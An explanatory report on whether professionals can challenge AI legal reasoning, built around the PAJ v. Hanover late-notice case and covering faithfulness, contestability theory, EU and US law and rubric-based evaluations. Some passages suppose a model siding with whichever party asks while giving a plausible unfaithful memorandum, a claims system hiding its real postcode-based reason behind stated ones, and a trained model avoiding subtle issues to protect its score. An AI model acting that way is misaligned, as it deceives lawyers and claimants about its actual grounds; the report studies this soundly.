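# Can AI systems explain their legal reasoning clearly enough for professionals to challenge it?

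## What professionals need from an AI's explanation

A lawyer can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether an insurer has to pay a claim. The output includes a conclusion and reasons for it: a rule, some cases and an account of how the rule applies to the facts. Lawyers who sign advice based on this reasoning, judges who adopt it and regulators who act on it are responsible for it, so they need a way to find its weaknesses.

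The demand for explanations in law is older than AI. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that judges have to justify every step of a decision so that the parties can appeal and the public can scrutinise the result. AI changes where the reasons come from. Here, an explanation means the reasons an AI system gives for an answer, in whatever form the reader sees them.

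### The parts of a legal analysis

American law schools teach students to set out an analysis in four parts, known as IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. Columbia Law School's *Organizing a Legal Discussion* (2024), a student handout, applies all four parts to each legal question separately. The issue is the question that the facts raise. The rule section gives the governing law, with general rules before exceptions and sources in order of authority (constitution, statutes, regulations, then court decisions from the highest court down). The application ties the rule to the facts and is usually the longest part. Students learn to repeat the rule's key phrases there so that a reader can match each fact to the element it is supposed to satisfy.

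A dispute over an insurance claim illustrates these parts. PAJ, a jewelry manufacturer, held a liability policy from Hanover Insurance that covered "advertising injury", including copyright infringement. The policy required PAJ to report any claim "as soon as practicable". In 1998 Yurman Designs demanded that PAJ stop marketing a jewelry line, and a month later Yurman sued PAJ for copyright infringement. PAJ did not realise that the policy applied and did not notify Hanover until four to six months after the suit began. Both sides agreed that the notice was late and that the delay had not harmed Hanover.

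Two lower courts found for Hanover. In 2008 the Texas Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to four, and Justice O'Neill's opinion for the majority fits the four parts closely:

- Issue: does late notice defeat coverage if the insurer suffered no harm from the delay?
- Rule: only a material breach of contract by one side excuses the other from performing. Whether a breach is material depends, among other things, on how much of the expected benefit the other side loses.
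- Application: the delay cost Hanover nothing, so PAJ's breach was immaterial.
- Conclusion: Hanover could not deny coverage because of the late notice.

An authority is the statute, treaty article, precedent or contract clause said to govern a legal question. Choosing one was the hard part of PAJ's case. O'Neill relied on *Hernandez*, a 1994 decision in which the same court applied the material-breach rule to a policyholder who settled a claim without the insurer's consent. Hanover relied on *Cutaia*, a 1972 decision in which the court excused an insurer after a harmless delay of five months. The facts of *Cutaia* look closer to PAJ's, but the policy in *Cutaia* expressly made full compliance "a condition precedent" to any action against the insurer, and PAJ's policy does not contain those words.

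Later courts take the holding from a decision. *How It Is Determined What Rule a Precedent Establishes* (Eisenberg, 2022) defines the holding as the rule that the court stated governed or decided the case before it. The holding binds lower courts and the deciding court itself, while most other legal statements in an opinion are dicta, which are not binding. The federal Fifth Circuit, which must apply Texas law in cases of this kind, later took its late-notice rule directly from the holding in PAJ's case. But holdings can be hard to distinguish from dicta. *Defining Dicta* (Abramowicz and Stearns, 2005) argues that the legal system has never developed meaningful definitions of the two terms, even though lawyers assume they know dicta when they see it. For example, O'Neill also remarked that PAJ's notice clause reads more like a promise than a condition. A lawyer could present that remark as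 a further ground for the decision or dismiss it as an aside, and the opinion doesn't label it as either.

IRAC has limits as a checklist. Linna and Linna note that it has no letter for facts or evidence, and they use it only to organise discussion. PAJ and Hanover had agreed on the facts that mattered, but when parties dispute whether a delay did harm, the result may depend on who has to prove it (in Texas, the insurer). An analysis that omits the burden of proof is then incomplete.

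### How a model produces its answer and its reasons

A language model writes everything, including citations, reasons and conclusions, in small pieces called tokens, choosing each according to probabilities that it computes from all the text before it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model therefore generates its reasons by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. A paragraph on why Hanover must pay may not match whatever produced the answer "Hanover must pay", and the reader cannot tell from the paragraph whether it does.

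Legal software can show its users four quite different things as the model's reasoning.

The chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Because each token depends on the text before it, the chain of thought can shape the answer, and it improves results on hard problems. It may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI. The blog post *what is reasoning* (2026) notes that these traces "really are just text", which software routes into a separate stream. Few lawyers will ever read a trace. Developers can obtain the raw text from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that the company's hosted models do not offer it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, no setting returns the raw chain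 of thought either.

Developers can instead get a summary of the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and its newest models return no thinking text by default. OpenAI supplies a summary of GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning only if the developer requests one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the raw text. So a law firm's software may display a summary or nothing, depending on a setting that the lawyer never sees. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but users cannot check this. A summary may drop the detail that a challenger wants, for instance that the model first applied *Cutaia* and then abandoned it.

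Most legal users read reasons written after the answer. A memorandum may open with the issue and end with the conclusion, but a model that worked through the problem in a hidden chain of thought may have settled on the conclusion before it began writing, so the memorandum's structure is not evidence of the order in which the model reasoned. Asking "how did you reach this?" produces another explanation written after the fact. On several recent Claude models, the question may even lead to a refusal, because Anthropic's safeguards can block requests to reproduce internal reasoning in the response.

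In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of statutes and cases and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. A link to a source lets the reader open *Hernandez* and read it, but does not establish that *Hernandez* influenced the answer or that the case supports the sentence beside the link. Linna and Linna add that the most common search methods can miss relevant documents because they match texts by similarity of meaning, which is not the same as legal similarity. A search on PAJ's facts could easily rank *Cutaia* above *Hernandez*.

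### Plausibility, faithfulness and contestability

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a competent reader. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines plausibility as seeming logical and coherent to the audience, whether or not the explanation is correct. Plausibility depends heavily on the reader's expertise, which Herrewijnen and colleagues complain that studies tend to ignore. In their example, a layperson finds medical jargon convincing, but a doctor spots the flaw. Similarly, a policyholder may accept a confidently worded paragraph on conditions precedent that a Texas insurance lawyer would reject for leaving out *Hernandez*.

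Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Some researchers also call an output faithful when it matches the material the user supplied, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that many people confuse the two meanings. A vendor who advertises "faithful" summaries of insurance policies probably means that the summaries match the policies, not that they show how the model produced them.

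A decision is contestable if a person can use the available information to show that it is wrong and have it changed. Contestability depends on institutions as well as on the text of the explanation, and both theorists and legislators have described it more formally.

PAJ's dispute shows how the three come apart. Suppose that PAJ's own lawyer asks a model about the claim and receives a memorandum that cites *Hernandez*, applies the material-breach rule and finds for PAJ. The law is right and an expert would approve. Yet the model might have leaned towards PAJ because the request came from PAJ's side, and might have found for Hanover had Hanover's lawyer asked. Such an explanation is plausible and unfaithful, and no amount of rereading would expose it. (How often stated and actual reasons diverge is a matter for experiment.)

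If a model writes "notice came five months late, so coverage fails", and lateness did drive its answer, then its explanation is faithful. A Texas insurance lawyer would still see at once that the reasoning is bad law. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation. Such an error is easy to challenge because the explanation shows it.

A letter from an automated claims system might read: "The delay harmed our ability to defend the suit, the breach was material, and we decline the claim." The policyholder cannot contest this because the letter contains no evidence of the harm and names nobody who could reconsider the decision. This is true even if the reasoning is sound and the letter accurately reports how the system worked.

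Conversely, a professional can refute a model's argument without learning anything about the model. Suppose its memorandum bases PAJ's claim to coverage on a 1973 order of the Texas State Board of Insurance, which stops insurers from using harmless late notice as a defence. Hanover's lawyer can read the order, see that it covers bodily injury and property damage but not advertising injury, and refute the argument.

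Herrewijnen and colleagues want readers to evaluate a model's reasons as arguments, not as reports of how it reached its answer, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The first view seems right for a single memorandum that a lawyer checks in full, because the argument's soundness depends on its sources, whatever produced it. Faithfulness starts to matter when the reader cannot check everything, when one system will handle thousands of claims, or when the worry is about an influence that no competent author would write down, such as which side is asking.

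### What a challenger must be able to do

A professional who wants to test an AI's legal conclusion has four tasks.

1. Find each step. The reader should be able to point to the issue, the rule, the facts the model assumed and the inference that joins them. In PAJ's case that includes the agreed fact that the delay did no harm, which a hurried memorandum might leave unstated.

2. Check each source. The authority has to exist, to have been in force at the relevant time, to bind the court in question and to support the point for which the model cites it. A near miss can look convincing. Section 11 of the UK's *Insurance Act 2015* also prevents insurers from relying on certain harmless breaches, but it concerns terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular loss. The government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* give the example of a missing window lock, which should not defeat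 a claim for flood damage. A duty to report claims promptly probably falls outside the section altogether. The section also differs from Texas law on proof, since the policyholder has to show that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss.

3. Identify the step on which the result depends. Much of O'Neill's opinion deals with whether the notice clause was a condition or a promise. For the majority that question did not decide the case, because an insurer had to show harm either way. For the four dissenters it did. A challenger who cannot tell which step carries the result may spend a day on one that could fall without changing anything.

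4. Learn what would change the result. Proof that the delay had harmed Hanover would have done so. A fixed deadline for notice might have: Wilson Elser's *when is late notice really too late* covers a later Texas dispute over a policy with a specific time limit, in which the court observed that neither the Texas Supreme Court nor the Fifth Circuit had decided whether the insurer must show harm.

The last two tasks may require running the model again with a fact or an authority changed, which the challenger can't do with the explanation alone. Linna and Linna argue that when AI output supports a judicial decision, the other side can demand the exact prompt as evidence, and someone has to defend the choice of model as a choice of method. A single rerun may not settle much, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

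### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal rules and theories of contestability set out what a challenger should receive, but not whether any AI system provides it. Lawyers who grade AI explanations measure how plausible the explanations seem to experts, and they catch some errors of law. Other methods are needed to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its answer. A researcher can keep the facts the same, replace the legal authority and see whether the answer changes. This shows what the answer depends on, but not how the model produced it. Studies of models' chains of thought and internal computations investigate that process, often in models smaller than the ones lawyers use.

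Experiments that give human judges and AI models the same case show whether both respond to the same features. Testing whether an explanation helps anyone catch a mistake requires experiments with readers, and these sometimes show that a persuasive explanation makes errors harder to notice. Tests that challenge a model's answers show whether it corrects errors or abandons sound answers under pressure. Court records and audits of commercial legal tools come closest to practice, but court records contain mainly the failures that somebody noticed. All the experimental results come from particular models at particular dates, so a finding about a model from 2024 is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 until someone repeats the test.

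## What theory and law require of an explanation that can be challenged

In two 2026 papers, philosophers and computer scientists tried to define contestability precisely enough to test explanations against it. Their examples are mostly automated decisions about loans and jobs, so the results apply only partly to legal reasoning.

### Contesting a decision and doing better next time

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. They use "revoke" broadly, to include reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. The information need not describe the inside of the model. For example, a measure of the model's uncertainty about a case can support a demand for review even though it doesn't explain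 the result.

Most research on explaining automated decisions has aimed at what the field calls recourse, which means telling people what to change so that their next application succeeds. In Huang and Grote's example, software rejects a job applicant and the explanation is that one more internship would have led to an interview. An applicant who acts on this explanation accepts the rejection instead of challenging it.

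In PAJ's dispute with Hanover, recourse would have meant advising PAJ to report its next lawsuit promptly. That advice is sound, but it would not have helped with the claim Hanover had already refused. To contest the refusal, PAJ had to find and attack the assumption behind it, which was that a delay in reporting defeats coverage even when it does no harm. An insurer also benefits from recourse, because customers learn to report claims earlier, but it loses money when they learn that it refused a claim by mistake.

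Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. The difference is similar to that between getting permission to appeal and winning the appeal. Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard. They also assume that no human takes part in the decision, although one normally does in legal work. They concede that when a human does take part, the challenger must also learn how that person used the model's output.

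Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision. Their main example is a loan. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The lender cannot observe y, so it looks at features x, such as income and existing debt, and wants to approve anyone whose true probability of repaying, p(x), is above a threshold τ. It doesn't know p either, so it relies on a trained model's estimate, p̂, and a record of the applicant's features, x̃, which may contain mistakes. It approves the loan if p̂(x̃) > τ.

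A decision can therefore be wrong in two ways. It is normatively contestable if it differs from y, as when the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from what p(x) warrants, that is, if the applicant's true features justified a different answer at the lender's own threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker findings. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly about some person with similar features, and the model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is off for some similar person. Neither is a reason to reverse the decision being challenged, since almost every model makes mistakes somewhere.

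### What the common methods give a challenger

Three methods dominate the literature on explaining a single output. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have reversed the result, such as $5,000 more income. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many slight variations of the case and fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs. Each weight indicates how that feature affected the result. Anchors searches for a short rule, such as "long loan, low savings", under which the model almost always gives the same answer in similar cases.

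The hope is that a person will compare the explanation with common sense and notice a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues built an example from 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have granted one of 1,382, and LIME likewise gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Asking for more money should not make approval likelier, so something is wrong with the model. (It was a decision tree that they let grow until it fitted its training data too closely. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, slightly worse than approving everybody.)

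But the refusal may still have been correct. Suppose that a single score from 0 to 1 equals each applicant's true chance of repaying, and that the lender should approve above 0.5. A faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, who then learns that a score of 0.26 would have succeeded. Two nearly identical applicants get opposite answers, so the model must be wrong about one of them, but its mistake is approving the applicant at 0.26. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that LIME and Anchors have the same limit. Even when the reader's common sense is right, a conflict between it and the explanation shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the case being explained.

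Huang and Grote are a little more hopeful about counterfactuals, because some of them justify a challenge by themselves. An applicant who would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, has grounds to demand a review. That counterfactual may be hard to get, because many are true at once (he might also have succeeded with another year's experience) and the organisation that made the decision can choose which to disclose. The counterfactuals that help a challenger usually concern features that nobody may lawfully consider, such as race, whereas those used for recourse concern things that people can change. Combinations of features also have to be checked. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. The number of checks therefore grows exponentially with the number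 of forbidden features.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people put their own "what if" questions to the model, with a case worker to help them choose what to ask. The number of questions has to be limited, because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data from it. Huang and Grote accept that their remedy would be expensive.

Three other kinds of evidence do better, according to Freiesleben and colleagues.

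The first is a wrong input. If a bank has recorded a mortgage applicant's debt incorrectly, and the model approves her once the figure is corrected, the bank has no good reason to stand by its refusal. Showing people their records reveals such errors more reliably than any counterfactual does, as Huang and Grote also point out.

Disagreement between equally good models is another. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same procedure on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. If her data warrant approval, 70 models are wrong about her, and if they warrant refusal, 30 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The proof doesn't cover repeated runs of one language model, such as a chatbot that finds for PAJ in 70 runs out of 100, but a lawyer would still be right to take that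 split as a reason to examine the answer more closely.

Finally, a person can challenge a decision with evidence that the system did not use. A student whom software flags for cheating can produce handwritten notes and early drafts. PAJ won its case because the delay did no harm, a fact that a claims system would miss if it recorded only the dates of the lawsuit and the notice.

These definitions cover challenges claiming that a decision fails the decision-maker's own standards, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude challenges to the standards themselves. That suits a lender, who wants to know who will repay, but it leaves out much of what lawyers argue about. PAJ and Hanover disagreed about the rule, so no hidden value of y could have settled their dispute. The formal work is therefore a good guide to challenging the facts and predictions behind a decision, but a poor guide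 to challenging the law it applies.

### One refusal, two grounds

Even an explanation that states the rules correctly can mislead a person who relies on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar families that have net assets above $100,000 or own a home suitable to live in, and this family is barred on both grounds. Google's Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, was given the rules and the application. It wrote that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation, but did not mention the home. The family could bring its assets under the limit, apply again and be refused again because of the home.

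The explanation contained nothing false, but it named one ground for refusal and left out another that was sufficient alone. Arunkumar shows that fixing one ground reverses a refusal only if the fix also removes every other ground. A change in the applicant's income might remove two grounds that both depend on it, but meeting a limit on assets does not lift a bar on homeowners. Arunkumar encoded seven rule systems, three for US benefits and four for computer access. In six of them, 95% to 100% of the refusals with several grounds could not have been reversed by fixing any one ground, however accurately the explanation stated it.

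Twenty language models from late 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then explained refusals under these rules. Arunkumar scored an explanation as valid if some change to the facts it cited would have reversed the refusal. For refusals with several grounds, the five strongest commercial models gave valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for open models of 8 to 21 billion parameters. With four or more independent grounds, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. The test was lenient, because an explanation could pass without telling the applicant which change to make. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, following their advice exactly reversed the refusal in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

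Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not catch the problem. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one ground in full, 37% would still have left the applicant refused after acting on them. Arunkumar also tried LLM graders, which are language models that score another model's output. When the graders were asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, with little difference between explanations that would work for the applicant and those that would not. The best grader, GPT-6 Luna, separated the two groups almost perfectly when it was asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for every rule that caused the refusal also helped, by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve.

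Arunkumar studied recourse, but the same logic applies to a challenge. If the family proves that the agency miscounted its assets, it still won't get a flat, because the home remains a bar. Similarly, when a court gives two independent grounds for a decision, an appellant who attacks only one will normally lose. An explanation that a professional can challenge therefore has to list every ground and state which of them would be enough alone. The IRAC structure doesn't impose this demanding requirement.

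### Must the stated reason be the real one?

In Arunkumar's tests, a fixed set of rules made the decision, so anyone could check the explanation against those rules. When a language model produces both the decision and the reasons, there are no such rules to check the reasons against, and scholars disagree about whether this should matter legally.

One view is that a legal reason is a justification and should be judged on its merits. Esposito (2022), in *Transparency versus explanation*, observes that people explain themselves without revealing their neural connections, and argues that algorithms likewise need not disclose their operations, but need to produce reformulations that make sense to the person asking. This view reflects a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew for science in 1938, between the context of discovery and the context of justification. A chemist may have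 thought of a molecule's structure in a dream, but what matters is whether the evidence supports it. Legal theorists have applied the same distinction to judges, who may begin with a hunch.

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, apply the argument to government decisions made with AI. An official who explains a decision speaks for the institution and reconstructs its reasons, whatever the official privately thought. People's motives are hidden too, and judges' written reasons are incomplete. Slosser and Olsen conclude that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, and that AI could in principle meet that standard as well as a human.

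This view is stronger than it first appears, because a justification commits whoever gives it to more than the decision at hand. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) separates explaining a decision (finding the main factors that led to it) from justifying it (showing why it was right), and cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's point that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. "Late notice defeats coverage" applies to every policyholder who reports late. PAJ can test it on other cases and find one where the result is absurd, without asking what anyone was thinking. By contrast, a printout of a model's computations gives an advocate nothing to argue against. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, makes a similar point: a machine that can offer only a causal account of its data processing is hardly taking part in legal argument.

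The other camp wants an explanation to give the actual causes of a decision. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, whom Slosser and Olsen quote as opponents, wrote in 2023 that administrative law looks for reasons "which were actually considered" by the person deciding. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) says that a legal explanation should show how certain factors led to the outcome in a specific situation. It should also have "counterfactual faithfulness", meaning that the factors it names actually made a difference to the outcome.

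This camp's practical argument is that people waste effort challenging reasons that did not drive the decision. An insurer's system might turn down claims from certain postcodes but write letters that give late notice as the reason. A policyholder proves that the notice was on time. The insurer runs the claim again, the system refuses it again, and the new letter cites a missing receipt. The policyholder can challenge each stated reason, but disproving it does not change the outcome. If the postcode stands in for race, the policyholder may have a discrimination claim, but that claim depends on the postcode's role in the decision, which the letters conceal.

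Which view is right seems to depend on what happens after the challenge. If a court or a senior lawyer will decide the question afresh, the cause of the first answer hardly matters, because a new decision will replace it. If the case goes back to the same system, or if the complaint is about an improper influence, a stated reason that did not affect the answer is worse than no reason. American administrative law treats human officials in roughly this way. Courts normally judge an agency by the reasons it gave and do not investigate what officials were thinking. But in 2019 the US Supreme Court sent back the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the census, because the evidence did not match the stated reason.

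Causes are also harder to pin down than the second camp implies. In the housing case, the family's assets and its home were each enough to bar it, so changing either one alone would not change the refusal. The simplest causal test would therefore find that neither ground made a difference. A tester has to vary the grounds together to see their effect. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and argues that no measure of faithfulness is right for every purpose. The choice depends on the form of the explanation, the rules about what it has to disclose and the purpose of the disclosure. Its case study is a procedure by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo for generating adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender turned them down.

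Esposito raises a concern about both camps' positions. Legal language is often ambiguous on purpose, and she fears that algorithms will explain too much and too precisely, leaving less room for interpretation and so for contesting decisions. A system that turned "as soon as practicable" in PAJ's policy into "within 90 days" would remove an argument that the policy leaves open. Her concern is reasonable if the system's output becomes the rule, but if the output is only a memorandum, precision probably helps the challenger, who can easily compare "90 days" with the policy and reject it.

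Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, focuses more on the institutions around explanations than on either kind of explanation. Abiri argues that people can accept a system without being able to analyse each output if they get published principles, short letters of reasons when the stakes are high and a predictable review. In the postcode example, the review would help the policyholder more than a better letter would, provided that someone other than the system carried it out.

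### Explanations built from attacks and replies

If legal reasons are meant to be open to attack, an explanation could show the possible attacks and the answers to them. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) propose this in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*. They draw on Stephen Toulmin's model of an argument, which has six parts: the claim, the speaker's confidence in it, the supporting facts, the inference from the facts to the claim, the general rule behind that inference, and the exceptions. They then use a method introduced by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung to connect arguments in a graph that shows which arguments attack which others.

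In one example, a car hits a pedestrian who crossed on a red light, and each side blames the other. The driver first points to the red light, and the other side answers that the pedestrian is a child who doesn't understand traffic rules. The driver also argues that the child ran out unpredictably. The child's side replies that there was time to stop. The driver says he reacted as well as he could, and the child's side says he was distracted; these two arguments attack each other. Finally, the child's side says that the driver was speeding, and the driver has no reply.

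Under Dung's method, a set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack one another and the set hits back at every attack from outside. A preferred set is an admissible one to which nothing can be added. Prajescu and Confalonieri find for the child because that side has a set of five arguments and the driver a set of only four. That is a mistake. The driver's four arguments are not an admissible set at all, since none of them answers the points about the child's age and the speeding. Working through the attacks gives two preferred sets. In one, the driver was distracted and is at fault. In the other, the driver reacted as well as he could, and neither side's claim about fault survives. Their sizes are irrelevant. The result depends on whether the driver was distracted, and on who has to prove it. (Prajescu and Confalonieri put that burden on the driver, which does favour the child.)

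The slip shows an advantage of the format, because anyone with the list of attacks can redo the calculation, find the error and see which step the result depends on. A page of fluent prose about the accident would have hidden both the error and that step. A more elaborate version attaches a value to each argument, such as customer protection or fairness, and uses the court's ranking of those values to decide which attacks succeed. A challenger could then dispute the ranking openly.

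Whether such a graph is also faithful depends on how the software uses it. If a program computes the verdict from the graph, the graph is faithful by construction, and deleting an argument shows exactly what it contributed. If a language model reaches a verdict and then draws a graph to fit, the graph may not reflect how the model reached it. Even in the first design, a person or program has to choose which arguments to include, and the graph doesn't show what was left out. Prajescu and Confalonieri illustrate their proposal with invented disputes, and the future work they list includes testing in real courts.

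### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known right to challenge an automated decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When it allows such a decision, the person can normally demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

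On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the algorithm is enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

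The judgment draws on both camps. The phrase "actually applied" rules out a merely plausible justification, while the demand for intelligibility rules out an unfiltered account of the model's workings. The Court also linked the explanation to the right to contest, since people cannot effectively challenge a decision they do not understand. Yet it suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result, might be transparent enough. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations alone should not count as adequate compliance. In their reading, the GDPR arguably also gives people access to their recorded data, "what if" queries and some measure of how much the results of equally good models differ. No court has to accept that reading, which goes further than the Court's ruling.

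For legal professionals, the GDPR has two large gaps. First, Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply when a lawyer reads an AI memorandum and then forms an independent view. The Court did read "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, where it held that the score itself counted as one. Second, the GDPR protects only natural persons, so a company like PAJ could not use it.

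The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some decisions in which humans take part. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and three of its articles are relevant here.

- Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its capabilities and limits.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand those limits, stay alert to the temptation to rely on the output too much, and disregard or override it.
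- Article 86 gives a person whom a decision seriously affects the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system owes this explanation.

Prajescu and Confalonieri treat AI in the legal field generally as high-risk, which is too broad. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems covers those that help judges or arbitrators to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. A law firm's research assistant is normally outside it. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) concentrate on tools that assist courts, and look to the GDPR and the AI Act for rights to explanation that would help people contest what those tools contribute. Article 86 of the AI Act is a natural basis for that, but it provides a right to an explanation and no right of appeal,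 so a challenger has to find the remedy elsewhere.

Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027 as the date for Article 86. Under the Act as adopted, that date is only for certain AI in regulated products, and from 2 August 2026 Articles 13, 14 and 86 apply to the high-risk systems the Act lists. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, for the listed systems until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter, although its scope depends on which systems count as high-risk. Article 113 sets the dates, so its current version is the place to check before invoking any of these articles.

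### American rules of evidence

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 86. The nearest federal proposal was a draft rule of evidence, Rule 707, which the judiciary's rule-makers published for comment in 2025. It covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. A court could have admitted such evidence only if it met Rule 702's standards for expert testimony, which require that it help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

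Proposed Rule 707 is not law and looks unlikely to become law. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an October abstract in which the evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period". Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* more cautiously describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the proposal, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI.

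Bellin points out that experts already have to show that their AI tools are reliable, but no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He proposes treating statements by AI as hearsay, the category for what a witness reports somebody else saying outside court. Courts would then exclude such statements unless an exception applied. Like Rule 707, this would control what a party may use to prove facts. An AI memorandum about what *Hernandez* means is legal argument, not evidence, and neither proposal would require anyone to explain how the model arrived at it. American lawyers and judges depend instead on professional duties and court guidance about checking AI work.

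## Studies in which lawyers grade AI explanations

Researchers now grade the written legal reasoning of language models, as law schools grade that of their students. An expert writes a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain, and human or machine graders check each answer against it.

### Court judgments as answer keys

Lee, On and colleagues (2025) based the rubrics in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* on court judgments because rubrics are expensive to write by hand. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. The researchers excluded cases in which the judge has discretion over the result, such as claims for damages, so that each remaining case has one correct court order. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn each judgment into a statement of facts and a tree of issues. The claimant's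 request is at the top of the tree, and the issues on which it depends are below, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

In one case, the beneficiary of an insurance policy sued for payment after the insured person died. The insurer owed money only if the death was an accident, and an accident had to be sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether the cause of death was external depended on whether the person had choked or had died from an existing condition. The court dismissed the claim.

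A model that takes the test receives the facts and the claim, predicts the court's order and explains why. The maximum score is 10. The right order earns 5 points. If the tree has N issues below the top, the answer earns 2/N for each issue it raises and another 3/N for each of those that it decides as the court did. Suppose a case has four issues, and an answer gives the right order, raises three of the issues and decides two of them correctly:

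5 + (3 × 2/4) + (2 × 3/4) = 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.0

Two answers can get the same total score even when one is much easier to challenge. An answer with the right order and no reasons scores 5, and so does an answer that decides every issue correctly but gets the order wrong. A lawyer would much prefer the second, because its mistake is easy to see.

Lee and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71. Some answers raised the right issue but decided it wrongly. In the insurance case, for example, o3 wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked. Other answers missed issues. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small Korean model, never listed the three conditions for an accident and analysed irrelevant points. A reader can find o3's error by checking the report, but has to know the law already to notice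 what EXAONE left out. Models also missed more issues at the deeper levels of the tree, where disputes tend to be about particular facts.

When Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on these scores, it got more orders and issues right but raised fewer issues. They suggest that it learned to avoid subtle issues, where a wrong answer is worse than none. Those are often the issues an opposing lawyer would want to see. Adding retrieved statutes and precedents to the model's input improved all three parts of the score, by about 0.4 points in total.

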